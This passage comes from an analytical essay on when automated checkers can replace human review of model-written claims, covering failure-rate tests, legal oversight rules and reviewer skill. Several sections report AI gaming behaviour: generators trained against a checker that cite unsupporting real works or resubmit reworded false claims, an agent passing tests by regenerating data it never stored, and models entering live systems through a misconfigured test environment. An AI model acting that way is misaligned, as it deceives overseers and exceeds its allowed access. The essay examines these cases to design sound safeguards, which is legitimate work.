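A person's errors should overlap less with a model's than another model's would, because people learn so differently from models. Ghanem makes this argument but treats it as something to measure, and notes that people lose some of their independence if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. Tuning models on people's preferences may also create some overlap by favouring fabrications that people find convincing.

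Even a mediocre checker can be valuable if it fails on different inputs. Suppose the checker in the example has already reduced errors to 1.85% of inputs. Running it again would reduce them to 1.08%, if its two verdicts on the same input were otherwise unrelated. A person who misses half of all errors, easy and hard alike, would instead reduce them to 0.92%. The person does better, despite an average miss rate nearly five times the checker's, because they catch half of the hard errors and the checker catches only 40%.

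## What must an automated checker show before it takes over?

Many chemical plant engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much to rely on each safeguard between a fault and an accident. LOPA credits a safeguard only with the failure rate that the plant can demonstrate. The same rule suits a checker that is about to become the last safeguard against fabrications.

### How engineers credit a safeguard

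A layers of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with an estimate of how often a fault such as a blocked drain occurs, and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Harsono, Waters and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method*, give an example for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. With the existing safeguards, three possible causes would together lead to a release 0.00026 times a year, or once in about 3,800 years. If the laboratory will accept only one release in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails no more than 0.00001/0.00026, or 3.85%, of the time.

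A firm can set a target miss rate for a checker from the number of fabrications it can tolerate. Suppose it publishes 10,000 model-written claims a year, and 2% of them are fabricated before checking. A checker that misses 10% of those 200 fabrications lets through 20 a year. If the firm can tolerate only one a year, the checker must miss no more than 0.5%.

Harsono and colleagues count a safeguard only if it is specific to the hazard, independent of the other safeguards, dependable and auditable. In its glossary, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) requires a safeguard to work unaffected by the event that started the trouble or by any other safeguard. It lists seven attributes, including access security and management of change.

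For claims made by a language model, "specific" means that a catalogue search counts as a check for invented titles but not for misquotations. "Dependable" means that somebody has measured how often the checker misses fabrications, and "auditable" means that an outsider can confirm both that measurement and individual verdicts.

*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) sets out a strict rule for independence in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). If a worker's mistake starts the trouble, nobody in that person's work group counts as a safeguard against it, not even the supervisor, because colleagues quickly come to trust one another. A second group counts only if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find mistakes, and has records showing that it checks independently. Applied to models, the rule would give a generator no credit for reviewing its own work, and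 two reviews by the same checker would count as one.

That is harsher than the evidence warrants, because partly independent checkers do remove errors. But LOPA multiplies failure rates, which gives the wrong answer when failures coincide. Engineers then have to use more detailed methods, and a developer with two related checkers has to measure how many fabrications get past both.

### The credit for a person

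HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may lower that to one in a hundred. Bridges and Clark put the failure rate for responding to an alarm at about 5% under the best conditions, and normally round it up to 10%. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and its operator must treat the two as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a more demanding standard.

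Bridges and Casarez (2020) say in *LOPA in Action* that a site can claim the ordinary credit for a safeguard, a 10% failure rate, only if it has records of drills in which workers did the right thing fast enough at least 90% of the time. Claiming a 1% failure rate requires records of 99% success, and a safeguard that can't reach 90% gets no credit.

By that standard, the specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment wouldn't count as a safeguard, because they missed more than a quarter of the false claims. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since an operator gets an alarm when something is wrong and a reviewer doesn't.

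Plants often break these rules. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), the first two of whom helped originate the method, complain that users pick failure rates from published lists without testing their own equipment, and that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. An organisation would make the same kind of mistake with a checker if it accepted the vendor's benchmark score without running its own tests.

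Another common mistake is to leave part of the safeguard out of the calculation. In studies from several companies, pressure-relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but workers had left a shut-off valve in the same pipe closed 1% to 4% of the time, which kept the relief valve from releasing any pressure. Similarly, if a checker's judging model misses 1% of fabrications, but its search fails silently on 3% of claims and the software then lets those claims through, the real miss rate is about 4%.

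### Seven requirements

Applied to fabrication, the criteria lead to seven requirements, each with its own test:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A low enough miss rate on the generator's own fabrications | Run the checker on this generator's claims after establishing which are false, and count the false ones it accepts |
| A false-alarm rate that users will tolerate | Run it on true claims from the same kind of work and count the rejections |
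| Known coverage | Measure both rates separately for each kind of claim |
| Evidence from outside the generator | Replace the evidence with an unrelated document and see whether the checker stops accepting the claim |
| An "unable to check" verdict that blocks the claim | Disconnect the search or remove the source, and count the claims that still get through |
| A record that others can replay | Give an outsider the stored evidence for a sample of verdicts and compare conclusions |
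| Retesting after a change to either model | Try to put a new version into service without new test results, and see whether the system allows it |

The thresholds a checker must meet should depend on how much harm a missed fabrication would do and whether anyone could undo it. A wrong date in an internal memo doesn't justify the same testing as a wrong drug dose.

### How many errors a test needs

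Suppose a checker misses a share *m* of fabrications. The chance that it catches all *n* fabrications in a test is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. When this chance is below 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that the real miss rate is lower than *m*. The boundary is where

(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, or *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a checker catches all 30 fabrications in a test, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 10%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 fabrications without a miss, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The firm that needs 0.5% would need about 600.

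A checker can miss a fabrication and still pass, but only on a larger test. To show a miss rate below 1%, it may miss one fabrication out of 473 or two out of 628. The developer has to choose the size of the test in advance, because someone who keeps adding fabrications until the results look good will eventually pass a bad checker. Repeating the whole test causes the same problem. A checker that misses 1% of fabrications has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a set of 300, but nearly a two-thirds chance of at least one perfect score if its developer tries 20 fresh sets.

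A checker also needs to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it will catch all 300 fabrications only 22% of the time. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, it will do so 74% of the time.

These figures assume that each fabrication is an independent trial. Errors from the same report often have a common cause, so 300 errors from 30 reports provide less evidence than 300 from 300 reports. If each report contributes ten errors and the correlation between verdicts within a report is 0.2, the 300 errors are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 107, independent ones. Catching all 300 then shows only that the miss rate is below about 2.8%.

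The answers in the test set must also be correct. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. They found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. One task asked for a list of chemical structures in a standard notation, but the scoring script looked for the name of a drug. In a test for a 1% miss rate, a few errors like this could make a perfect checker fail. Wrongly marking a false claim as true would instead hide a miss if the checker accepted the claim.

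### Whose errors to use

The simplest way to build a test is to plant false claims among real ones. The tester changes a figure in a true sentence or invents a reference, and so knows exactly what the checker should reject. But these planted errors may be easier to catch than the generator's own. Testers plant the kinds of error they think of, by hand or with a program, while the generator's fabrications are statements to which it assigned a high probability. A checker with similar training may also assign them a high probability and miss them. Han therefore argues that only the generator's own errors give a valid miss rate.

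Seeded tests can also understate a checker's false-alarm rate. The best detector in *HalluPeer* wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the untouched reviews in the seeded test, an estimate based on its published accuracy, precision and recall. On real reviews, the rate was 22.1%. The two figures come from versions of the detector trained on different conferences' reviews, which may explain part of the gap. A more likely reason is that Lin and colleagues built the seeded test from reviews that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviewers' opinions. This probably removed many of the odd but legitimate comments that cause false alarms.

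Finding enough natural fabrications takes a lot of work. If 2% of claims are fabricated, a tester has to investigate about 15,000 to find 300. At 15 minutes each, that takes 3,750 hours, and the investigators will miss some. The sample has to be random and include claims that the checker accepted, because a tester who investigates only rejected claims won't find the fabrications the checker missed.

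It takes less work to put the generator in a situation where the truth is known beforehand and let it make its own mistakes. Sethi and colleagues did this with tools that always failed, and Smyth and colleagues did it with file reviews they could check against the log. The circumstances are artificial, though, and may produce a different mix of errors from everyday work.

Ghanem recommends a test set that combines the generator's own errors, errors seeded by somebody else, and matching items with no errors. Comparing the checker's miss rates on the two kinds of error lets the developer use later seeded errors to estimate its miss rate on the generator's own. Suppose the checker misses 2% of the seeded errors and 6% of the generator's own, a coincident-failure ratio of 3. If it then misses 4% of a later round of seeded errors, the developer should expect it to miss closer to 12% of the generator's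 own, as long as the ratio hasn't changed.

Running the checker twice on each known fabrication shows whether repeating checks is worthwhile. If it accepts 300 of 1,000 fabrications in each run and the runs are unrelated, both runs will accept about 90 of the same fabrications. If both accept the same 153, the correlation between the runs is 0.3, and repeating the check will help much less. According to Han, two runs are enough to estimate the correlation but not to estimate how many fabrications the checker always misses. A handful of runs can't separate those from the ones it misses nineteen times out of twenty.

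### One rate for each kind of claim

An overall miss rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of claim. Suppose a checker catches every error in a test with 285 invented titles and 15 real works that don't support the claim. Its overall miss rate for that mixture is below 1%. But with only 15 errors of the second kind, the test can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 18% for that kind. If the generator starts to miscite real works more often, the overall figure no longer applies. Showing a miss rate below 1% for each of the four kinds of fabrication would take about 1,200 errors instead of 300.

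Checkers can also fail outside the material they were built for. Lin and colleagues tried four existing fact-checking programs on whole peer reviews, and none did much better than guessing. A developer should therefore state which kinds of claims, subjects and documents the tests covered, and the checker should treat anything else as out of scope.

### False alarms that users will accept

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the use, but the number of claims in a document sets a practical limit on it. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, a report with 200 true claims has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. At 5%, the same report would have ten false alarms on average.

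People may also start to ignore a checker that is usually wrong when it objects. With prevalence *p* and miss rate *m*, at least half of the rejections are correct only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than

*p*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*).

If 1% of claims are fabrications and the checker misses 5% of them, its false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.96% if at least half its alarms are to be real. If a better generator reduces fabrications to 0.1% of claims, the false-alarm rate would have to be under 0.1%. Half is an arbitrary standard, and a hospital might accept ten false alarms for each real error. In a similar spirit, HSE advises plants not to raise alarms for matters that aren't worth an operator's attention, and to keep track of nuisance alarms and operators' opinions.

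The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate because true claims are plentiful. The 3/*n* rule also applies here, so if the checker rejects none of 300 true claims, the tester can conclude that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

### When the checker cannot check

A checker needs three verdicts: supported, contradicted and unable to check. If a database is offline, a source sits behind a paywall or a page comes back garbled, the software should withhold the claim until someone has settled it. A program that rejects a claim only if it finds a contradiction, like the judge in *NewsBench*, would let such claims through, because a failed search finds no contradictions.

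A simple test can show whether the checker approves claims it cannot verify. The tester cuts off its search, gives it an empty document, sends it a claim in an unsupported language and asks it about a private conversation, then counts how many claims it approves. It should approve none, and any approval is an ordinary software fault that a programmer can fix.

An evaluation of a checker should report how often it returns "unable to check", along with its rates of missed fabrications and rejected true claims. A checker that returned this verdict for every claim would be useless, even though it would never miss a fabrication or reject a true claim. Deng's Goal-Autopilot came close to doing this on the SWE-bench Lite tasks.

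Another test changes the evidence to see whether the checker uses it. After the checker accepts a true claim, the tester replaces the source with an unrelated one and runs the checker again. If it still accepts the claim, it is relying on its memory or on how plausible the claim sounds. When Jin and colleagues did this with medical images, most of the verdicts stayed the same.

A record lets others find out why a checker went wrong. It should contain the exact wording of the claim, the version of the document, the date, the passages the checker used, the versions of both models and the verdict. The passages have to be stored copies, because web pages change. The record also has to include the model's original output, because a model may give a different answer when rerun, whereas a database lookup on the same data should give the same result.

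### After either model changes

Chemical plants typically audit the testing of a safeguard after a year and every five years after that, according to Bridges and Casarez. Language models change too quickly for that schedule. Ghanem recommends remeasuring the coincident-failure ratio whenever a new model, vendor or round of tuning affects either the generator or the checker. A new generator may make fewer of the mistakes that an unchanged checker catches and more of those it misses.

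Some evidence suggests that small changes matter little. Lin and colleagues trained their detectors on errors planted by one model, Qwen3-32B, and tested them on errors planted by two others. The F1 score changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But all three models followed the same instructions about what kind of error to plant, so the fabrications they produce without such instructions could differ much more.

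Full retesting takes hundreds of labelled errors for each kind of claim, which would be a lot of work to repeat every few weeks. A developer can reduce that work by keeping the old version in service until the new one passes, and by reusing situations with known answers. Reusing the same fabrications is less safe, because the old generator produced them.

Between tests, near misses are a useful warning. Bridges and colleagues say a plant should record 20 to 100 near misses for each accident, but the industry records about two. For a checker, a near miss would be a fabrication that it accepted but somebody happened to notice before acting on it.

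### Comparing the checker with real reviewers

An automated checker can make mistakes and still be better than the people it replaces. Researchers usually use a non-inferiority trial to show that a cheaper or easier method is about as good as the existing one. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of performance they would accept. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin.

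The best precedent is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

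Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The margin was 20%, so the trial would succeed if the data ruled out a rate in the AI group more than 1.2 times the rate in the standard group.

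| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed. AusDoc's headline, that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, overstates the result, because the interval is also consistent with no difference or a moderate increase. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to Femtech Insider.

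Interval cancers made this a particularly good trial because they revealed errors that everyone had missed at screening. But they are rare, so the trial needed more than 100,000 women to observe about 175 of them.

MASAI tested a more cautious change than replacing human review. The AI often replaced the second radiologist, but at least one radiologist still read every examination. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered within a few years, whereas a fabricated reference may never be. A trial of fabrication checkers would therefore need investigators to search a random sample of accepted documents from both groups for fabrications, without knowing who or what had checked them.

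The number of fabrications needed depends on how good the checker is. For an 80% chance of success and the usual confidence level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)] / (*d* + *m*₁ − *m*₂)²,

where *m*₁ is the reviewers' miss rate, *m*₂ is the checker's and *d* is the margin. If both miss 30% and the margin is 5 percentage points, each group needs about 1,300 fabrications. If the checker misses only 20%, about 130 are enough. These are counts of fabrications, so at a prevalence of 2% the larger trial would involve around 66,000 claims in each group.

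Reviewers in such a trial should work under their ordinary conditions, with the usual deadlines and few errors to find. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues studied missed far more planted cancers in the clinic than in an experimental session, so comparing the checker with reviewers in an experimental session would set too high a standard. The trial should also compare the whole current review process with the whole proposed one. If a person and a program now check each document together, a program that matches the person alone could still let through many more errors than the pair.

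A checker that passes its trial by doing no worse than people who miss 30% of fabrications may still be far from the 0.5% miss rate the firm needs, so it must also meet that absolute target. Repeated replacements can also add up to a large decline. If each new checker is allowed to be 5 points worse than the last, three replacements could raise the miss rate from 30% to 45% without any of them failing its trial. Comparing every version with the original reviewers avoids this.

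### Guarantees from declining to answer

Most checkers produce a score, such as the probability that the evidence supports the claim, and accept claims above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces misses but leaves more claims undecided. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose a tester has the checker score 99 known fabrications and accepts a new claim only if it scores higher than all of them. If a new fabrication comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks first and is accepted is 1%. More generally, with *n* known fabrications and a threshold at the *j*-th highest score, the chance is at most *j*/(*n* + 1). This limit holds however badly the checker scores claims, although a bad checker will accept few true ones.

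The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 fabrications that the tester might have drawn. The threshold from any one set has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of a miss rate above 1%. Using 299 fabrications, and again accepting only claims that beat them all, reduces that chance to 5%. The simple test needs the same sample size because the calculation is the same.

Selective prediction usually controls a different quantity, the share of errors among the answers that a system does give. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to image recognition. They could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence if the system classified only about 60% of the images. (An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's top five.)

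For text, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that splits a model's answer into claims and removes the least certain ones until the remaining answer meets a chosen guarantee of correctness. The method achieved guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. With newer models, more text should remain at the same guarantee level. But even a 90% guarantee allows an error in one answer out of ten, which is far too many for a final check.

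The guarantee's main assumption is that future claims resemble the labelled ones. A new generator, an unfamiliar subject, or someone trying to fool the checker breaks that assumption. The guarantee is also an average, so a checker can meet a 1% limit overall while missing 20% of one uncommon kind of fabrication.

If the generator starts to fabricate more often, a guaranteed limit on the miss rate still holds, provided that the fabrications are of the same kinds, but a guaranteed limit on the share of accepted claims that are false does not. If 1% of accepted claims are false when 5% of all claims are fabricated, about 4.6% will be false when 20% are fabricated.

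A checker with blind spots has to accept fewer true claims to meet the guarantee. Suppose it gives its highest possible score to 60% of true claims and 2% of fabrications. To get the miss rate down to 1%, it would have to stop accepting even the claims with the highest score, so it would accept nothing. The method is still valuable here because it keeps a dangerous checker from letting fabrications through and makes it obvious that the checker is useless.

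### Training a generator against its checker

Developers can train the generator by rewarding claims that pass the checker. This may well make the generator more truthful, but the generator could also learn to pass without being truthful. If the checker only looks up books in a catalogue, for example, the generator could stop inventing books and instead cite real ones that don't support its claims. Every reference would then pass, and the remaining fabrications would be harder to find.

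Training can make a checker's miss rate worse even if the generator learns no new tricks. Suppose that, in every 10,000 claims, a generator makes 450 fabrications of an easy kind, of which the checker misses 2%, and 50 of a hard kind, of which it misses 80%. Training then removes nine-tenths of the easy ones, which the checker had nearly always penalised, and leaves the hard ones:

| Per 10,000 claims | Before training | After training |
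|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 500 | 95 |
| Caught | 451 | 54 |
| Accepted | 49 | 41 |
| Miss rate | 9.8% | 43% |

The generator now produces less than a fifth as many fabrications. Rejections have fallen by almost 90%, but the number of fabrications getting through has fallen by only a sixth, so someone watching only the rejections would overestimate the improvement. If training also doubled the number of fabrications of the hard kind to 100, about 81 would get through, more than before, and rejections would still be down by more than 85%.

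An agent that can reword and resubmit rejected claims may eventually get a false one past the checker, even if it was never trained on the checker's verdicts. If each version of a false claim has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 41%. Limiting retries helps, as does treating every resubmission as suspicious.

HSE expects a plant's protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the controls that run the process, and the same separation makes sense here. A developer can train the generator with one checker and keep another for the final decision. The developer then can't train the generator on the final checker's verdicts, scores or test questions, or use them to choose between versions of the generator. Picking the version that passes most often also favours errors the checker misses, though more slowly than training does.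 The two checkers may still share blind spots, so the developer has to measure how often the final checker misses the errors that remain after training.

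## What is left for people when checking is automated?

A checker that met all seven requirements could take over the routine work of comparing claims with evidence. Ghanem argues that people would still have three functions: deciding what the output has to satisfy, taking responsibility for the result, and stopping the system. None of these involves approving individual outputs. Ghanem limits the argument to present law and the present abilities of machines, so how long each function lasts depends on whether it rests on the law or on those abilities.

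### Deciding what counts as correct

A checker can compare an output with a specification, but it can't determine whether the specification is right. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But it no longer stored the data, which nobody had written down as a requirement. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again when they were requested.

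More automated reviewers might not have helped, because they would have worked from the same incomplete requirements. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people generally can't prove that such requirements are complete. People often can't state a rule until they see something break it, and they change their minds as they see results. For example, a manager may decide that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. A model trained to predict the manager's judgements could match every past judgement and still get the next one wrong.

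People still have to decide what counts as a correct answer, except when the question is narrow. The arithmetic of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has a complete specification: for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*, the output must be (*x* + *y*) mod 256. Whether a book exists is nearly as simple a question. But if the checker must judge whether a summary of the evidence is fair, somebody has to decide what "fair" means and what the checker should do with claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

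Better models could draft specifications and look for omissions, so people may do that part of the work only while models are limited. People would still decide what a specification must require, however much models improved, because Ghanem's argument is about who is entitled to decide. For example, a hospital is entitled to choose what its patient summaries must contain, even if a model could guess its choice.

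### Answering for the result

Ghanem's argument for accountability is mainly legal. Current rules make a natural person or a legal person, such as a company, responsible for an AI system's risks, though Ghanem accepts that a country could choose otherwise. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false answer even though no employee had seen it, so being responsible for a claim doesn't always require an individual to check it.

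Another practical argument for holding a person accountable is that people take more care when they expect to justify a decision. But in McCormick v. Texakoma, a Texas judge sanctioned a lawyer who was responsible for her filing and still hadn't compared it with the cases it cited. Ghanem therefore adds that the accountable person needs real authority over the system and enough information, competence and time.

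### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the best-known rule on human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit and education. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The Act doesn't generally require them to check every output.

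The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second program can't take the place of either person. This requirement can be waived under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is considered disproportionate.

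Article 14 does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on technical standards being ready. Much ordinary model-written text, including a consultant's report like Deloitte's, probably falls outside the high-risk category.

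It is also unclear how a regulator would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge even to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

Another part of the Act, Article 50, has applied since August 2026 and requires publishers to label some AI-generated text. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, this duty apparently covers only text that no person has reviewed or edited. A publisher that replaced its editors with an automated checker might therefore have to start labelling its articles, even if the checker missed very few errors.

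### What courts require

American federal courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule doesn't mention software. A lawyer could argue that running a well-tested citation checker was part of a reasonable inquiry, and a judge might consider that when setting a penalty, but the lawyer would still be responsible for the filing.

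In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers who used generative AI to certify that a person would check its text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. An automated check alone couldn't satisfy that order.

None of these rules lets a program replace the person the rule designates. But software could still do most of the checking under all of them except Starr's order and the rule on biometric matches.

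### Stopping the system

Ghanem argues that people outside the system need the power to stop it, because someone could corrupt the data from which both the generator and the checker learned. Every check that relies on those models could then fail at once.

A model can also fail to stop when no one is attacking it. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which Claude models got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered the live systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access and treated the real systems as part of the exercise, so a safeguard that relied on them to notice the mistake would have failed.

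This argument supports independence more than human involvement. Ghanem accepts that a simple rule-based program could trigger the stop, as long as somebody sets its thresholds and takes responsibility for trusting it. So people are again needed mostly for accountability. For example, a publisher's software could halt publication whenever an audit found too many fabrications, and an editor would then decide which published articles to withdraw.

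Some decisions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. For these, Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", which an accountable person sets in advance to define what the software may do on its own. These actions should be reversible, and the software must wait for approval before doing anything else. An airline might let its chatbot state baggage size limits immediately but have it send refund questions to staff.

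### Three ways to use reviewers

After an automated checker has run, people can review every claim, only the claims it flags, or a sample of the claims it accepts. Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 claims a month, including 200 fabrications, and its checker misses 10% of the fabrications and flags 1% of the true claims. The checker then accepts 9,722 claims, of which 20 are fabrications, and flags 278, of which 180 are fabrications.

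Suppose also that a person takes 15 minutes per claim and misses 30% of the fabrications that the checker accepted, but judges flagged claims correctly because the checker supplies its evidence. If people only audit, the software discards every claim it flags.

| What people review | Hours a month | Fabrications left | True claims lost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 2,500 | 6 | 0 | Reviewers stop looking closely |
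| Flagged claims only | 70 | 20 | 0 | Nobody sees what the checker wrongly accepts |
| A random 500 accepted claims | 125 | About 19 | 98 | Most errors go out, and people learn of a problem late |

Reviewing everything takes about 16 full-time staff. It removes 14 more fabrications than reviewing only flagged claims, with about 170 hours of extra review for each one. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because only one accepted claim in 486 is false, which is rarer than cancer was in the mammography study that the 30% comes from, and reviewers know that the checker has already passed the claim. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with its measured error rate, since a reviewer who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing.

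People who see only flagged claims have an easier job, because about two-thirds of those claims are false. But they can't tell when the checker gets worse. If its miss rate rose from 10% to 50%, the number of fabrications getting through would rise from 20 to 100, while they would receive fewer claims to review, 198 instead of 278.

An audit can reveal that the checker has got worse. In a normal month, the 500 sampled claims contain about one fabrication, and the auditors find 0.7 on average. After the checker gets worse, they find about 3.6 on average. If the organisation investigates whenever they find at least three, it has about a 69% chance of noticing the change in the first month, and it would investigate needlessly in about 4% of normal months.

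Ghanem argues that auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action when volumes are high, but also lists this as an untested hypothesis. It seems unlikely to hold here if the audit only removes the errors it finds, because the audit would then catch more than full review only if the full reviewers missed about 96% of the fabrications. The audit could do better if each discovery led the organisation to repair the checker and rerun it on older claims.

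Reviewing flagged claims and auditing 500 accepted ones would take about 195 hours, or 8% of the time for full review. No true claims would be lost, and the organisation would have a good chance of noticing a failing checker. This seems the best default when the organisation can correct a claim later. Ghanem would still have a person approve each action that could do serious harm or that nobody could undo, provided there is time for a proper review. At 15 minutes per citation, a lawyer would need ten hours to check a brief with 40 citations, which is reasonable before a court filing.

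### Reviewers with an audit agent

Software can also help the people who still review. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that records each query, result and version of its code. A separate audit agent can search those records and answer a reviewer's questions about them.

To test it, they had AI agents write a paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and planted 36 errors in it. They left out errors that were very easy or almost impossible to find. Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the records and the audit agent.

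| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Of the 33 problems reported with the agent, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of the 21 reported without it. The others weren't necessarily false alarms, because an AI-written paper may contain errors that nobody planted.

The difference is large, but the study has only four people in each group, and Queen and colleagues call it preliminary. They also barred the group without the agent from using any AI tools, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from this particular agent, from the extra records, or from having any AI help at all.

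Even with the agent, the average reviewer found fewer than 10% of the 36 planted errors, and the four reviewers together found at most 14. They used their hour much better than the other group did, but if they had been the final check, they would have let most of the errors through.

The audit agent did far better alone on an easier task. Queen and colleagues gave it lists of 50 claims from a different project, half of them altered, and its F1 score was 0.965. Without the research records, its score was 0.268. Much of the benefit evidently comes from keeping good records, and a person may add more by questioning the agent than by repeating its search. In one session, a reviewer disputed an error the agent had reported, pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew its report.

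### How people lose the skill

People who rarely check may become worse at it. The closest field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, studied several medical centres that introduced AI assistance. After the introduction, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the drop.

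Evidence from aviation is similar. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted skill at flying a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Simulator tests also suggest that pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Checking claims is almost entirely a thinking skill, so people may be especially likely to lose it when checking is automated.

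Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a sensible organisation might let the skill decline. Let *K* be the reviewers' trained skill and *G* the information that the checker adds. If people wrongly reject 5% of good work, they detect a share

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

of the errors. Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution, and 0.25 is what an untrained person contributes. With an excellent checker, *G* is 16. If *K* is 0.48, the team detects 99.3% of errors, and another unit of skill would add only about 0.2 percentage points. If the checker fails, *G* drops to zero and detection falls to 21.5%. The extra unit would then have added about 16 points, but training takes time to work.

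The organisation therefore saves money by training staff less as its checker improves. In simulations of the model, an organisation with a much weaker checker keeps its staff in practice and detects 86.8% of errors normally and 75.0% when the checker first fails. The better checker is still worth having, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weaker checker.

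Retraining after a failure can come too late. If people lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, a team needs about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the required skill when the failure happens to stay at the required level until the training helps. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't cover how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

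### Keeping people in practice

Some industries already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes an annual test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers, who would do a minimum amount of checking without the software, take regular tests, and work under supervision if they fell behind. The minimum would be based on how many errors people need to catch, not on hours worked.

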